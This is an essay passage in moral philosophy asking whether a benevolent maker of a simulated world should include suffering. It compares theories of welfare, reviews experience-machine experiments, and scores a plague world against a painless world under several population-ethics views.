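The strongest objection to them is a case in which pain has no further effects. In her last hour, the child with plague is too weak to move or think, nobody can treat her, and she will die before the pain could traumatise her. The pain doesn't protect her, heal her or stop her from doing anything worthwhile. If how bad pain is depends only on its effects, this hour is no worse for her than an hour of dreamless sleep. They do say that intense pain can itself be harmful, but it is difficult to see what the harm could be here except how the pain feels. They also concede that a painless treatment is generally preferable to a painful one. If the two treatments otherwise have the same effects, only the pain itself could make the painful one worse.

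The evolutionary explanation for why we can feel pain also doesn't settle whether pain is bad for the animals that feel it. Love presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors raise children, but few people conclude that it has no other value.

### The runner, the child and the widow

To a hedonist, the pain in the runner's legs is bad for her, though her pride at the finish may outweigh it. She would be better off if a drug removed the pain and left the pride. On a preference account, it depends on what she wants. If she only wants to finish, the pain is an unwanted side effect, but she may want the race to be hard. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield report that climbers call this "Type 2 Fun", which is hateful at the time and fun only in retrospect, and that people who like it tend to move on to something harder once a challenge becomes easy. On an objective list account, finishing is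 an achievement, and the difficulty makes it a greater one. It is less clear that the achievement required pain, since a mathematician can work for years on a proof without physical pain, although being stuck is unpleasant too.

The child's pain is bad on all three accounts. It is bad on a hedonist account because of how it feels, on a preference account because she desperately wants it to stop, and on an objective-list account because agony belongs on any sensible list of bads. The accounts differ only about her death. A hedonist counts the happiness she will miss, and someone with an objective list also counts the friendships and knowledge. A preference account can explain why death is bad for an eight-year-old who wants to grow up, but it has difficulty with a baby who has no wishes about the future. None of the accounts makes the illness good for *her*. A doctor might learn from it and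 the neighbours might find courage, but any defence of the plague that relies on those benefits has to justify using her for other people's sake.

The accounts differ most on the widow's case. A hedonist would say that, for her own good, she should take the pill unless her grief will somehow bring her more happiness later. Someone who holds an objective list theory can say that she is right to refuse. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield quote Robert Solomon's description of grief as the continuation of love, and argue that not grieving at all would mean not having loved the person at all. Bramble is more cautious, arguing that when people welcome their grief, this sometimes shows that the grief is so bad for them that they can't cope with it.

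In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 53 per cent of people accepted an "experience pill" that makes life feel much better without changing how the person perceives the world. The study wasn't about bereavement, and people who would take a pill to feel better in general might well refuse one that stopped them missing a dead husband. But it suggests that many people don't insist on having the feelings their situation calls for.

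On a preference account, the widow's refusal seems to show that the pill is bad for her, since she wants to grieve. But the pill might change what she wants, so that afterwards she has no wish to grieve and is glad she took it. The pill is bad for her if we go by what she wants now, and good for her if we go by what she would want afterwards. We have some reason to start with the wants she has before anyone offers her the pill, but people in a world that a maker hasn't yet built have no existing wants to start with.

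### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give its users any experiences they wanted. A user would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and wouldn't know they were in the machine. Nozick asked his readers to ignore any duty to stay and help others, because other people could plug in too. He thought most readers would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, as well as have the experiences.

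If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that such contact really is good for them. The argument applies equally to any theory on which only mental states matter, including the view that a life goes well as long as you *believe* you are getting what you want.

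If the argument succeeds, it shows that something other than pleasure is good, but not that pain is ever good. Someone who refuses the machine for that reason can still want a world without suffering. The argument also doesn't count against simulated worlds in general. Shea (2017), in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, points out that a virtual world could contain human-like AIs with whom its user has genuine relationships. Simulated people who live among other conscious people have real friends, and their novels have real readers. The objection does apply if the maker fills the world with Bostrom's shadow-people, because a man whose wife feels nothing has the experience of being loved but isn't loved.

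Nozick never tested his prediction. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine disregarded part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down, so they weren't answering Nozick's question.

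Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He tested this by reversing the choice. In his scenario, which The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a program in an experience machine and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each of three versions to a different group of 24 undergraduates. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to unplug. The figure was 13 per cent when the real life was in a maximum security prison and 50 per cent when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

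The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the result for the reversed machine without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. Someone could value reality very highly and still not want to spend their life in a cell. It is more relevant to compare the 84 per cent who chose reality in Nozick's version with the 54 per cent who chose it when they knew nothing about their real lives. Status quo bias would explain this large drop, but the figures come from different students reading different stories, and with only 24 people in a group, 54 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent. The bias also can't have been overwhelming, because about half the students were willing to leave the only life they had known.

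Leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know, and reluctance to do that isn't a bias. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much this matters by asking American adults about a machine that offered a much more enjoyable life. Of 140 people, 42 per cent thought plugging in would be best for them. In a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so. A lot of what looks like attachment to reality or to the status quo may therefore be attachment to particular people.

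Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that De Brigard didn't remove the status quo but moved it into the machine, so any bias now favoured staying there. Weijers had tried to remove the status quo in his earlier study. He asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. The machine offered Boris a vastly more enjoyable life, and about 55 per cent of the students chose it for him, roughly 40 percentage points more than chose the machine in Nozick's version. Weijers later attributed 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making the status quo neutral. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the bias could account for between about a third and well over half of the change.

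About 45 per cent still chose reality for Boris, even though the machine offered him far more enjoyment. Rowland suspected many of those who chose the machine also valued reality, but thought so much extra pleasure outweighed it. So he rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy, equally long and equally new to Boris. Out of 81 people, 73 chose reality, and seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

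The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. Rowland reasonably replies that people who saw no difference would have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris would lose nothing if people chose reality for him, so anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality was valuable had a reason to choose it. Some may also have considered the good Boris could do for others in the real world, although they were told to ignore it.

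*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still offers status quo bias and risk aversion as explanations of why people refuse Nozick's machine. These explain refusals in Nozick's version much better than in Rowland's, where neither life was familiar and the machine couldn't malfunction. Together, the experiments suggest that most people think contact with reality is worth something, and that many would give it up for a much happier life. These results count against strict hedonism, but they fall far short of the decisive refutation that textbooks used to report.

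### When the maker chooses what people want

On a preference account, we normally take people's wants as given and judge whether the world satisfies them. But a maker chooses both the world and what its people want. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, changing their wants to fit the world is as good as changing the world to fit their wants. For example, a maker that wanted to include plague could design people who want plague.

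Shea briefly considers a virtual world of "masochistic agents" who enjoy the injuries that careless visitors inflict on them. He sets the idea aside because visitors who knew about it would lose their sense of making a real difference. For a benevolent maker, how the design would affect the agents matters more than how it would affect visitors.

It depends on what their enjoyment is like. If a broken arm simply feels good to them, they aren't suffering, and a hedonist would count their world as painless in the relevant sense, however it looks from outside. The design is troubling if the arm feels to them just as it does to us, so that they scream and beg for it to stop, but they also have a strong, settled wish to go through it. A simple preference account gives no grounds for condemning this if their wish to be in agony is stronger than their wish for it to end, because on balance they are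 getting what they want. A hedonist would say that their maker has created torture victims, even though they approve of the torture.

Bramble has another objection to Bradford's compromise, and it is especially strong against using her view to excuse the maker. Bradford thinks that welcoming a pain can cancel its badness. But if a pain is bad before you welcome it, welcoming it seems to be a mistake, and it is odd that a mistaken attitude should make the pain harmless. The objection often has a good answer in ordinary life, because people learn to like chilli or cold water by trying them repeatedly and finding that they do no harm. But the designed victims welcome agony because the maker installed that attitude, and not because of anything they found out about it.

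Philosophers have long had a similar worry about human beings, who often adjust their wants to fit what they can get. Aesop's fox did this when he decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. A servant who has never had the chance to do anything else may sincerely say that she wants only to serve. If we counted that preference in the usual way, we would have to conclude that her master had treated her well, and that the cheapest way to help the poor is to persuade them to want less.

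The usual fix is to count only preferences that are informed, autonomous or both. An informed preference is one the person would still have if they knew all the relevant facts and had vividly imagined the alternatives. An autonomous preference is one the person formed freely, without manipulation or oppression. The servant's preference may fail both tests. Perhaps she has never heard of a servant who left and opened a shop, and her master has spent thirty years telling her she is fit for nothing else.

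The information test rules out some preferences even among designed people. If they accept the plague because they think it purifies their souls, and it doesn't, their preference is based on a mistake and shouldn't count. But a maker can easily design people who pass the test. New facts change what we want mostly by showing us that something helps or hinders what we already care about. People designed to want fever for its own sake can accept that plague serves no purpose, that their maker could have left it out, and that there are worlds where nobody ever has a fever, and still want the fever.

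The autonomy test has the opposite problem, at least if it depends on history. If a preference doesn't count when someone else deliberately produced it, then none of a designed person's basic preferences count. That rules out their wish for plague, but also their love of music, their affection for their children and any wish to be free of pain. Nothing could then go well or badly for them, which is absurd. We didn't choose our basic wants either. We got them from evolution and upbringing, and we don't think our dislike of being burnt counts for less because of that.

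In another version of the test, a preference passes, whatever its history, if people endorse it when they reflect on it and could revise it if they didn't. This is more plausible for human beings, but a maker also designs how people reflect. It can give them a deep conviction that a life without agony would be shallow, and a habit of returning to that conviction whenever they have doubts.

The repair works for the servant because we can ask what she would want if she had grown up with other choices, and she would still be the one wanting it. A being designed from scratch has no earlier or unadapted self to compare it with. What the plague-lovers would want if their maker hadn't made them love plague depends entirely on which wants we suppose the maker would have given them instead, and with sufficiently different wants they might be different people.

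Giving people a choice would help a little. The maker could let each person spend some years with pain and some without, and then choose, as Boris did. This would catch careless designs, in which people turned out to dislike what their maker expected them to want. The maker would have to guard against status quo bias, since people who had spent most of their lives with pain might keep it out of habit. But the choice would still depend on wants that the maker selected, so it couldn't show that those wants were good.

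The maker's reason for giving people a preference doesn't settle whether they are badly off. If it made them want plague so that it could have a plague without guilt, that is a good reason to distrust the maker. Two people could still have the same wants and the same fever, even if one got the wants from a maker who needed an excuse and the other got them from a random mutation. It would be strange if only one of the fevers were bad for the person who had it.

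A maker could also go the other way and create people who want nothing that a painless world lacks. They might have no ambition to be brave and no wish for the sort of love that leads to grief. No one would be in agony, so this is much less disturbing than the plague-lovers. But it shows that preference accounts have trouble ranking lives even when nobody suffers. Let *S* be the number of a person's wants that are satisfied and *F* the number that are frustrated. We might measure how well the life goes by the proportion satisfied, or by the surplus:

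$$\frac{S}{S+F} \qquad \text{or} \qquad S-F$$

Suppose a woman satisfies 900 of her thousand wants, and a man has only one want, to sort beads, which he does all day. By the first measure, the share of wants satisfied, he is better off, with 100 per cent to her 90. By the second, satisfied wants minus unsatisfied ones, she is better off, with 800 to his one. But the second measure is just as easy to exploit. A maker could create someone who wants each second to be followed by another and so satisfies more than two billion wants in 70 years by doing nothing. Weighting the wants by strength doesn't help, because the maker can make them as strong as it likes. Antifrustrationists, who think that creating a want and then satisfying it is no better than never creating it, would say that none of these people gains from having extra wants.

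Hedonists can criticise the bead-sorter's life only if it contains less pleasure than it could. If sorting beads is blissful, they have to accept that his life is excellent. Objective-list theorists can say that he lacks friendship and knowledge, but they then have to tell a perfectly contented man that he would be better off with things he neither wants nor enjoys. Perfectionists can't rely on the same objection, because they derive what is good for a being from the capacities of its kind, and the maker chooses those capacities too. If it designs a species whose highest capacity is sorting beads, then by their standard the bead-sorter is flourishing.

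A maker that is unsure which account is right should therefore favor the contented, painless people, who are a much safer choice than the people who want to suffer. A world of people who want to suffer is bad according to hedonism and any objective list that counts agony as bad, and the preference account that permits it does so only because the maker arranged the preferences. Only someone who thinks the painless people are missing something good has a reason to object to creating them. That objection is a reason to give them friends and things to learn, and is a reason to make them suffer only if they can't have those things without suffering.

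## Third step: adding up the lives

Even a maker that knows how good or bad each life would be still has to compare whole worlds, which may contain different people or different numbers of people. Population ethics is the study of those comparisons, and its main theories disagree even about simple cases. Suppose the maker can run one of two simulations, which cost the same, or run neither:

- The plague world has 100 people. Ninety have lives worth +50 each, and ten catch the plague and have lives worth −80 each.
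- The painless world has 100 people, whose lives are worth +30 each.
- If the maker runs neither, nobody exists.

Each number is a stipulated score for the welfare of a whole lifetime. A life that scores below zero is not worth living for the person who has it. For simplicity, all the suffering falls in the ten bad lives, although the survivors of a real plague would grieve. The scores already include everything that is good or bad for the people concerned. If the painless lives are shallow, and shallowness is bad for people, their score of +30 already includes that harm, and a critic can't subtract it again.

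The maker also can't keep the ninety happy people and leave out the ten victims, because the example assumes that whatever lifts the ninety to +50 exposes some people to plague. A world with only the ninety would be better than the plague world on almost any theory.

### The total and the average

On the total view, one world is better than another if the welfare in it adds up to more. The totals are

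$$90 \times 50 + 10 \times (-80) = 3{,}700 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 \times 30 = 3{,}000$$

for the plague world and the painless world, and 0 if nobody exists. The plague world is therefore best and the empty world worst. On the average view, the better world is the one with more welfare per person, and the plague world wins again, by 37 to 30. An empty world has no average, so anyone who holds this view needs an extra rule to rank it.

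If you were about to become one of the 100 inhabitants, with an equal chance of being each of them, the painless world would guarantee you +30. The plague world would give you a 90 per cent chance of +50 and a 10 per cent chance of −80. Many people would take the guarantee. Some may simply dislike risk, but others may doubt that a life ruined by plague is only 1.6 times as bad as a +50 life is good. That doubt is a reason to change the −80, not to reject adding up the lives. If each victim's life were worth −150, the two worlds would tie at 3,000.

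The main problem with the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Greaves states it in *Population axiology* as the claim that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. The maker could get a higher total than the plague world's with 3,701 people at +1 each, whose few small pleasures only just make their lives worth having. This is a remote thought experiment for human parents, but a maker with a planet-sized computer could fill it with such lives if that were the most efficient way to raise the total.

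Rozas (2024) discusses the "very repugnant conclusion", in which the larger world also contains terrible lives. On the total view, a world with ten people at −80 and 5,801 people at +1 is better than a world with a hundred people at +50 and no suffering, because its total is 5,001 rather than 5,000.

The repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument for it that doesn't assume the total view. The argument starts with 100 people at +50 and adds 100 more at +2, whose existence harms nobody. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the extra people have lives worth living. The next step is a world in which all 200 people are at +27. Its average is higher (27 rather than 26) and welfare is shared equally, so it seems better. Repeating the two steps produces ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, until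 everyone has a life barely worth living. If no step makes things worse and some make them better, the last world is better than the first.

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, because a crowd of people at +1 has an average of only 1. But it sometimes implies that creating miserable people is better than creating happy ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. *In Defense of Repugnance* gives the example of a million people at +100. Adding a million people at −10, who will wish they were dead, lowers the average to 45. Adding two million people at +10 lowers it to 40, so the average view implies that adding the people at −10 is better.

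The average view also makes the maker's decision depend on people the maker can't affect. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, it includes people outside the simulation. Suppose there are 900 of them, at +60 each. Running the plague world would lower the overall average to 57.7 and running the painless world would lower it to 57, so on this view the maker should run neither. If the outsiders were at +10, either simulation would raise the average. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, quotes Parfit's objection that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Such research seems just as irrelevant to whether a maker should create a plague.

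### A higher bar for creating people

Critical-level views keep the total but raise the standard that a new life has to meet. Each person adds their welfare *w* minus a fixed critical level *c*, so a world's score is

$$\sum_i (w_i - c)$$

The plague world and the painless world each have 100 people, so with a critical level of 35, the maker subtracts 3,500 from each of their totals. The plague world then scores 200, the painless world −500 and the empty world 0.

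This ranking is strange because it implies that the maker should run the plague world if it can, yet would do better to create nobody than to create a hundred people who never suffer and are glad to be alive. Both worlds have 100 people, so a critical level subtracts the same total from each. It therefore affects how each world compares with creating nobody, but not which of the two is better. If the level is below 30, both worlds are better than creating nobody, and if it is above 37, neither is. Between those figures, only the plague world is worth creating.

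A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, because people at +1 now lower the score, but it brings back the sadistic conclusion. Adding five people at −60 changes the score by 5 × (−95) = −475, which is slightly better than the −500 from adding the hundred contented people. Greaves points out a dilemma for the theory's defenders. A low critical level allows something very like the repugnant conclusion, with vast numbers of people just above that level. If the level is high, creating people with rather good lives is bad, and worse than creating a few people in misery.

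Variable-value theories try to combine the total and average views. They multiply the average by a number that grows with the population but levels off, so adding people matters less and less as the population grows. These theories avoid the repugnant conclusion but not the sadistic one. The multiplier doesn't change the ranking of the two simulations, because it is the same for both.

Greaves describes a series of proofs, each showing that no theory can meet every condition in some set of attractive conditions. A typical set includes avoiding the repugnant and sadistic conclusions and never preferring a world that is both less equal and lower in total welfare. Accepting the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives avoids the conflict in all these proofs, which is one reason some philosophers accept it. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that every candidate theory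 implies some version of it anyway.

Parfit (2016) kept looking for an alternative, and proposed that enough people with a high quality of life would be better than any number of people whose lives are worth living but much less good. On this view, extra people at +1 always add value, but no number of them could be worth as much as the best lives. Rozas argues that some popular theories of this general kind still imply the very repugnant conclusion. A maker therefore can't reject a theory just for having one ugly implication, because that standard would rule out every theory.

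### Giving suffering more weight

On the total view, a point of misery cancels exactly one point of happiness. Someone who thinks that misery matters more can multiply it by a weight *k*, which makes the plague world's score

$$4{,}500 - 800k$$

The painless world contains no suffering, so it stays at 3,000. It overtakes the plague world once *k* exceeds 1,500/800 = 1.875, and the plague world is worse than creating nobody once *k* exceeds 4,500/800 = 5.625. For example, if suffering counts twice as much as happiness, the painless world wins by 3,000 to 2,900, and if it counts six times as much, the plague world scores −300. The plague world's lead on the total view therefore isn't very secure, since it disappears when suffering counts slightly less than twice as much as happiness.

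The best reason for the extra weight is that the ten victims receive none of the happiness that supposedly makes up for their suffering. A runner who suffers in training can later enjoy the medal, but a child who dies of plague gets nothing from the pleasant lives of ninety neighbours.

However, giving suffering extra weight can make a world count as bad even though it was a good prospect for everyone in it. Suppose each of 100 people has an even chance of a life at −10 or +15, a gamble worth +2.5 to each of them. If half of them win and suffering counts double, the world scores 750 − 1,000 = −250, so it would be better if none of them existed. A defender of the weight can reply that people may take risks for themselves that others may not impose on them. That is a good reply here, because the people in a simulation never get to accept or refuse the gamble.

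### Whether happy lives count in favour of creating a world

Most people think that a couple does nothing wrong by deciding not to have a child who would be happy, but that it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. Greaves quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the first judgement: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

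If happy lives give the maker no reason to create a world, but miserable lives give it a reason not to, only the ten victims affect the score. The plague world gets −800, and the painless and empty worlds both get 0. The maker should not run the plague world, but the welfare of the painless world's inhabitants gives it no reason to run that world either.

The philosopher John Broome noticed that these zeros can't be ordinary scores. Suppose a painless world at +30 is exactly as good as creating nobody. By the same reasoning, so is a painless world with the same people at +45. The two painless worlds would then be equally good, which is false because everyone is better off at +45.

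One way out is to say that creating happy people is neither better than creating nobody, nor worse, nor equally good. The two painless worlds could then both be incomparable with an empty one, even though the happier one is better than the other. Greaves warns against extending this to every pair of worlds with different inhabitants, because then we couldn't say that a world of blissful people is better than one in which different people live in hell.

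The asymmetry creates a more serious problem for a maker, at least in the version that adds up only the bad lives. A world with a billion people at +50 and one person at −1 scores −1, so the maker should create nobody. Almost any world like ours would also score below zero. A defender could say that happy lives can offset miserable ones, but that any happiness left over is no reason to create a world. The ninety happy people would then offset the ten victims, and the asymmetry would no longer give the maker a reason to avoid the plague world.

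Some philosophers try to explain our neutrality about creating happy people by restricting whose welfare counts, but this works badly for a maker. If only people who already exist count, the inhabitants of a world not yet made don't, so a world of a hundred torture victims is no worse than the painless one. The same follows if we count only people who will exist whatever the maker does, since it could choose to create nobody. Another proposal counts only the people who actually end up existing. If the two simulations would have different inhabitants, then whichever one the maker runs turns out better, the painless world by 3,000 to 0 or the plague world by 3,700 to 0, so the maker could justify either choice just by making it.

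Greaves also discusses theories that minimise harm, where someone's harm is the amount by which their life falls short of the best one they could have had. Suppose the same hundred people would live in either simulation. In the plague world, the ten victims fall 110 points short of the +30 they could have had, for a total harm of 1,100. In the painless world, ninety people fall 20 points short of +50, for a total harm of 1,800. Creating nobody causes no harm, so it ranks first, followed by the plague world and then the painless world. But if the two simulations would have different inhabitants (the non-identity problem), nobody in the painless world could have had a better life, so its harm is 0. The theory also has the odd implication that we should avoid creating someone with a wonderful life if we could have given them a slightly better one.

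Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) defends antifrustrationism, which applies a similar asymmetry to wants by treating a satisfied want as no better than no want at all. This is plausible for trivial wants. If the maker gives someone a wish that a certain pebble be grey, and the pebble is already grey, it is hard to believe that this improves the world.

Antifrustrationism is much harder to believe about a whole life. People in a painless world never suffer, but they can still have unmet wants. A woman might spend eighty happy years among people she loves and die without having seen a total eclipse, which she had mildly wanted to see. If satisfying her other wants adds nothing, and this one frustration counts against her life, it would have been better not to create her. On this view, the painless world is worse than no world at all unless its inhabitants get everything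 they want. The ninety happy people in the plague world also make it worse, to the extent that their wants go unmet.

### Negative utilitarianism and the world-destroyer

Strict negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is the only aim. They score the three options −800, 0 and 0, the same as on the asymmetry. But the asymmetry is about creating people, and is compatible with valuing the happiness of people who already exist. Strict negative utilitarians value even that happiness only as a way of preventing suffering.

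Negative utilitarianism grew out of a remark by the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed replacing "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" with the least avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart replied with the best-known objection in his 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before they die, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would give the ruler a duty to use it. Smart thought this was obviously wicked. He added that the view would even recommend somewhat painful murders, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people will usually be worse than a brief stabbing.

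Knutsson (2017) replies that adding up happiness and suffering in the usual way leads to equally bad conclusions. Suppose the maker has just started the painless world, and its hundred inhabitants are looking forward to their lives. The maker could delete them painlessly and run the plague world on the same computer. On the total view it should, because the swap raises the total from about 3,000 to 3,700. A negative utilitarian would forbid the swap because it would add suffering. Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something terrible is generally less objectionable than killing to make room for happier people. We sometimes accept killing to prevent something terrible, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill.

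The comparison with the vet isn't very close, since the vet kills the animal that is in pain, while Smart's ruler kills billions of people who want to live, including many whose remaining suffering would be slight. Still, Knutsson shows that Smart's case is a poor reason to prefer the total view, which also treats people as replaceable. It may be a better reason to reject any theory on which only the sum of welfare matters. A critic could object that negative utilitarianism recommends destruction in many more situations than the total view does. Knutsson answers that this claim requires a way of counting possible situations, but it surely matters that negative utilitarianism recommends destroying even a paradise in which one person will have a mild headache.

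Negative utilitarians also give practical replies. Pearce, for example, has argued that nobody could plan the extinction of all life without causing distress, so a negative utilitarian needn't support it. These replies are reasonable for human beings, but they don't help with a maker that can stop a simulation instantly, before anyone inside has time to be afraid.

Johan Gustafsson has tried to find objections that apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that the ordinary total view faces matching cases that are worse. The same organisation's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes that professional philosophers have all rejected negative utilitarianism. It cites Knutsson's list of academics who have described themselves as sympathetic to the view, such as J.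 W. N. Watkins, who called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian".

Smart's objection is much weaker before a world exists, because a maker that decides not to run a simulation kills nobody and disappoints nobody inside it. Someone can therefore think the ruler is a monster for killing people and still agree with the negative utilitarian that the plague world should never begin. But negative utilitarianism still implausibly ranks the painless world as equal to no world at all. It implies that a maker that could create a hundred people with happy lives and no suffering would have no reason, for their sake, to do so.

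### Whether happiness can outweigh the worst agony

A fixed weight such as 1.875 or 6 still lets enough happiness make up for any amount of misery. In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the philosopher Roger Crisp says he thinks this may be wrong about the worst pain. He uses a test from C. I. Lewis, in which you judge an outcome by imagining going through all the experiences in it. Crisp asks whether you would accept an offer from God to live through every pleasure and pain still to come on Earth. He says he wouldn't be eager to accept. To apply the test to the plague world, you would imagine living all hundred lives, including the ten.

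Crisp then asks whether all pains and pleasures fit on one scale. Some people would choose a barely perceptible headache, however long it lasted, over a year of the most appalling agony. For them, no amount of headache is as bad as the agony. Crisp suggests that, similarly, perhaps no amount of happiness can make up for such agony. His main example is an hour of torture by electric shock, which one victim said was like having every bone broken at once.

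He develops this claim in a longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, and extends it to other goods, including achievement, knowledge, relationships and beauty. He says only that the view is at least as reasonable as the alternatives, not that it is true. If it is true and the plague causes agony that bad, the maker can't offset the agony by making the other ninety people happier, even by raising them from +50 to +5 million.

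Critics of the view that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst pain ask where on the scale such pain begins. They imagine a series of hours of pain, from a sore hangnail to electric torture, each only slightly worse than the one before. Enough happiness can make up for the hangnail. If nothing can make up for the torture, then somewhere in the series a tiny increase in voltage must turn a pain that happiness can outweigh into one that it can't. Crisp compares this to baldness. We know that a man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair isn't, even though we can't say which lost hair makes the difference.

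The comparison with baldness shows that we can recognise agony without defining it precisely. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because nothing of great importance happens when a man loses the hair that makes him bald. But on Crisp's view, a small rise in voltage somewhere in the blurry region turns a harm that a few good years could outweigh into one that a billion blissful lives could not. He can say that the quality of the experience changes as pain becomes agonising, as it does when a painting becomes beautiful. But pain seems to become agonising gradually, and a gradual change doesn't explain a sudden jump in how much the pain matters.

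Another objection divides the torture into pieces. Someone might reasonably refuse a very long and happy life if it began with an hour of torture. It seems foolish to refuse the same life if it contains 3,600 separate seconds of that pain, spread over many years. Crisp replies that people who find this refusal foolish may be failing to add the seconds together properly. He also says that much of what makes torture bad, such as dread of the next few minutes, takes longer than a second.

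A maker could give 3,600 people one second of agony each, with no warning and no memory afterwards, instead of giving one person an hour. If Crisp is right about dread, the hour is much worse. In that case, a connected experience of terror and despair can't be outweighed, but the sensation of pain alone might be. This would matter for a simulated plague, since a delirious patient may feel severe pain without being able to dread what comes next.

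Crisp also doubts that most of us are in a position to judge. People who have been tortured often say they can't convey what it was like, and even they may not remember it accurately. The nineteenth-century writer Harriet Martineau, who had severe pain from a tumour, wrote that she could remember having been in pain but couldn't recall the sensation. A survivor who now says that life was worth it may therefore be underestimating the pain. On the other hand, someone being tortured can hardly give fair consideration to a thousand years of happiness. Crisp thinks this person still knows better than anyone what torture is like, but the judgement also requires knowing what the happiness is like.

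There may be joys we can't imagine that are great enough to outweigh an hour of torture. Crisp responds that there may also be unimaginable horrors, so the two possibilities cancel out. That is a fair answer about the future of the Earth, which nobody controls, but it doesn't work for a benevolent maker, which could create the joys without the horrors.

Mogensen gives a more formal argument that some suffering can't be outweighed. It starts from two claims that many people find plausible:

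1. A large enough number of tortured lives is worse than *any* number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many wonderful lives we add to a world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living makes the result worse than adding nobody.

Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that they don't depend on unaffected people. He uses these assumptions to strengthen the first claim, concluding that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad ones, say a thousand. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the first claim.

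Now let *X* be the existing population and *Y* any number of people with good lives. If ≻ means "is better than", then for some number *n* of slightly bad lives,

$$X \;\succ\; X + Y + n\,[\text{slightly bad}] \;\succ\; X + Y + [\text{tortured}]$$

The left-hand comparison is the second claim, and the right-hand one follows from the strengthened first claim. Together they mean that no number of good lives can justify adding one tortured life. If a life at −80 counts as tortured in this sense, the plague world would be worse than nothing even with ninety trillion happy people.

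Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, because it seems to imply that it would be better if sentient life died out. He finds that giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations does very little to help reject the argument. The choice is mainly between rejecting the first starting claim, which means accepting that enough people whose lives are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion people in lifelong agony, and rejecting the second, which means accepting that some lives are so good that they could justify adding *any* number of slightly bad ones.

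Rejecting the second claim seems the least uncomfortable option, particularly if the slightly bad lives are only a little worse than not existing. But all the options are uncomfortable, and the argument makes it reasonable to take seriously the idea that some lives are too terrible for a maker to create, however much others would benefit.

The threat of extinction is also more of a problem for us than for the maker, because we can't guarantee that no future human being will be tortured. Mogensen mentions that someone could set the threshold so low that we can't be sure anyone will ever fall below it, but it's rather unrealistic to hope that nobody in our world will. A maker could build its simulation so that nobody falls below the threshold, for instance by making people lose consciousness before their pain becomes extreme. It could then include toothache and failed exams, and add up the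 rest of the good and bad as usual.

Many people object to the plague world without having any view about thresholds. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Some citizens leave when they learn about the child, and many readers sympathise with them. One explanation is that no amount of happiness can outweigh the child's suffering. Mogensen thinks it more likely that readers object to using the child, and points out that leaving the city doesn't help her. He imagines a different case, in which the child lives far away and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy the city. He doesn't have the same reaction to that case. If he is right, the story isn't evidence about how to add up lives. The objection to using someone could still be a reason not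 to create the plague world, if its maker would be using the ten victims to make the others happy.

### A happier painless world

The total view favoured the plague world only because each painless life was worth +30. Suppose the maker finds a way to raise that to +45 without adding any suffering or other drawback. The painless world then has a total of 4,500 and an average of 45, compared with 3,700 and 37 for the plague world. Both the total and average views now favour the painless world, even though neither principle has changed.

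| How to score the worlds | Plague world | Painless, +30 | Painless, +45 | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,700 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Average | 37 | 30 | 45 | none |
| Suffering counts double | 2,900 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
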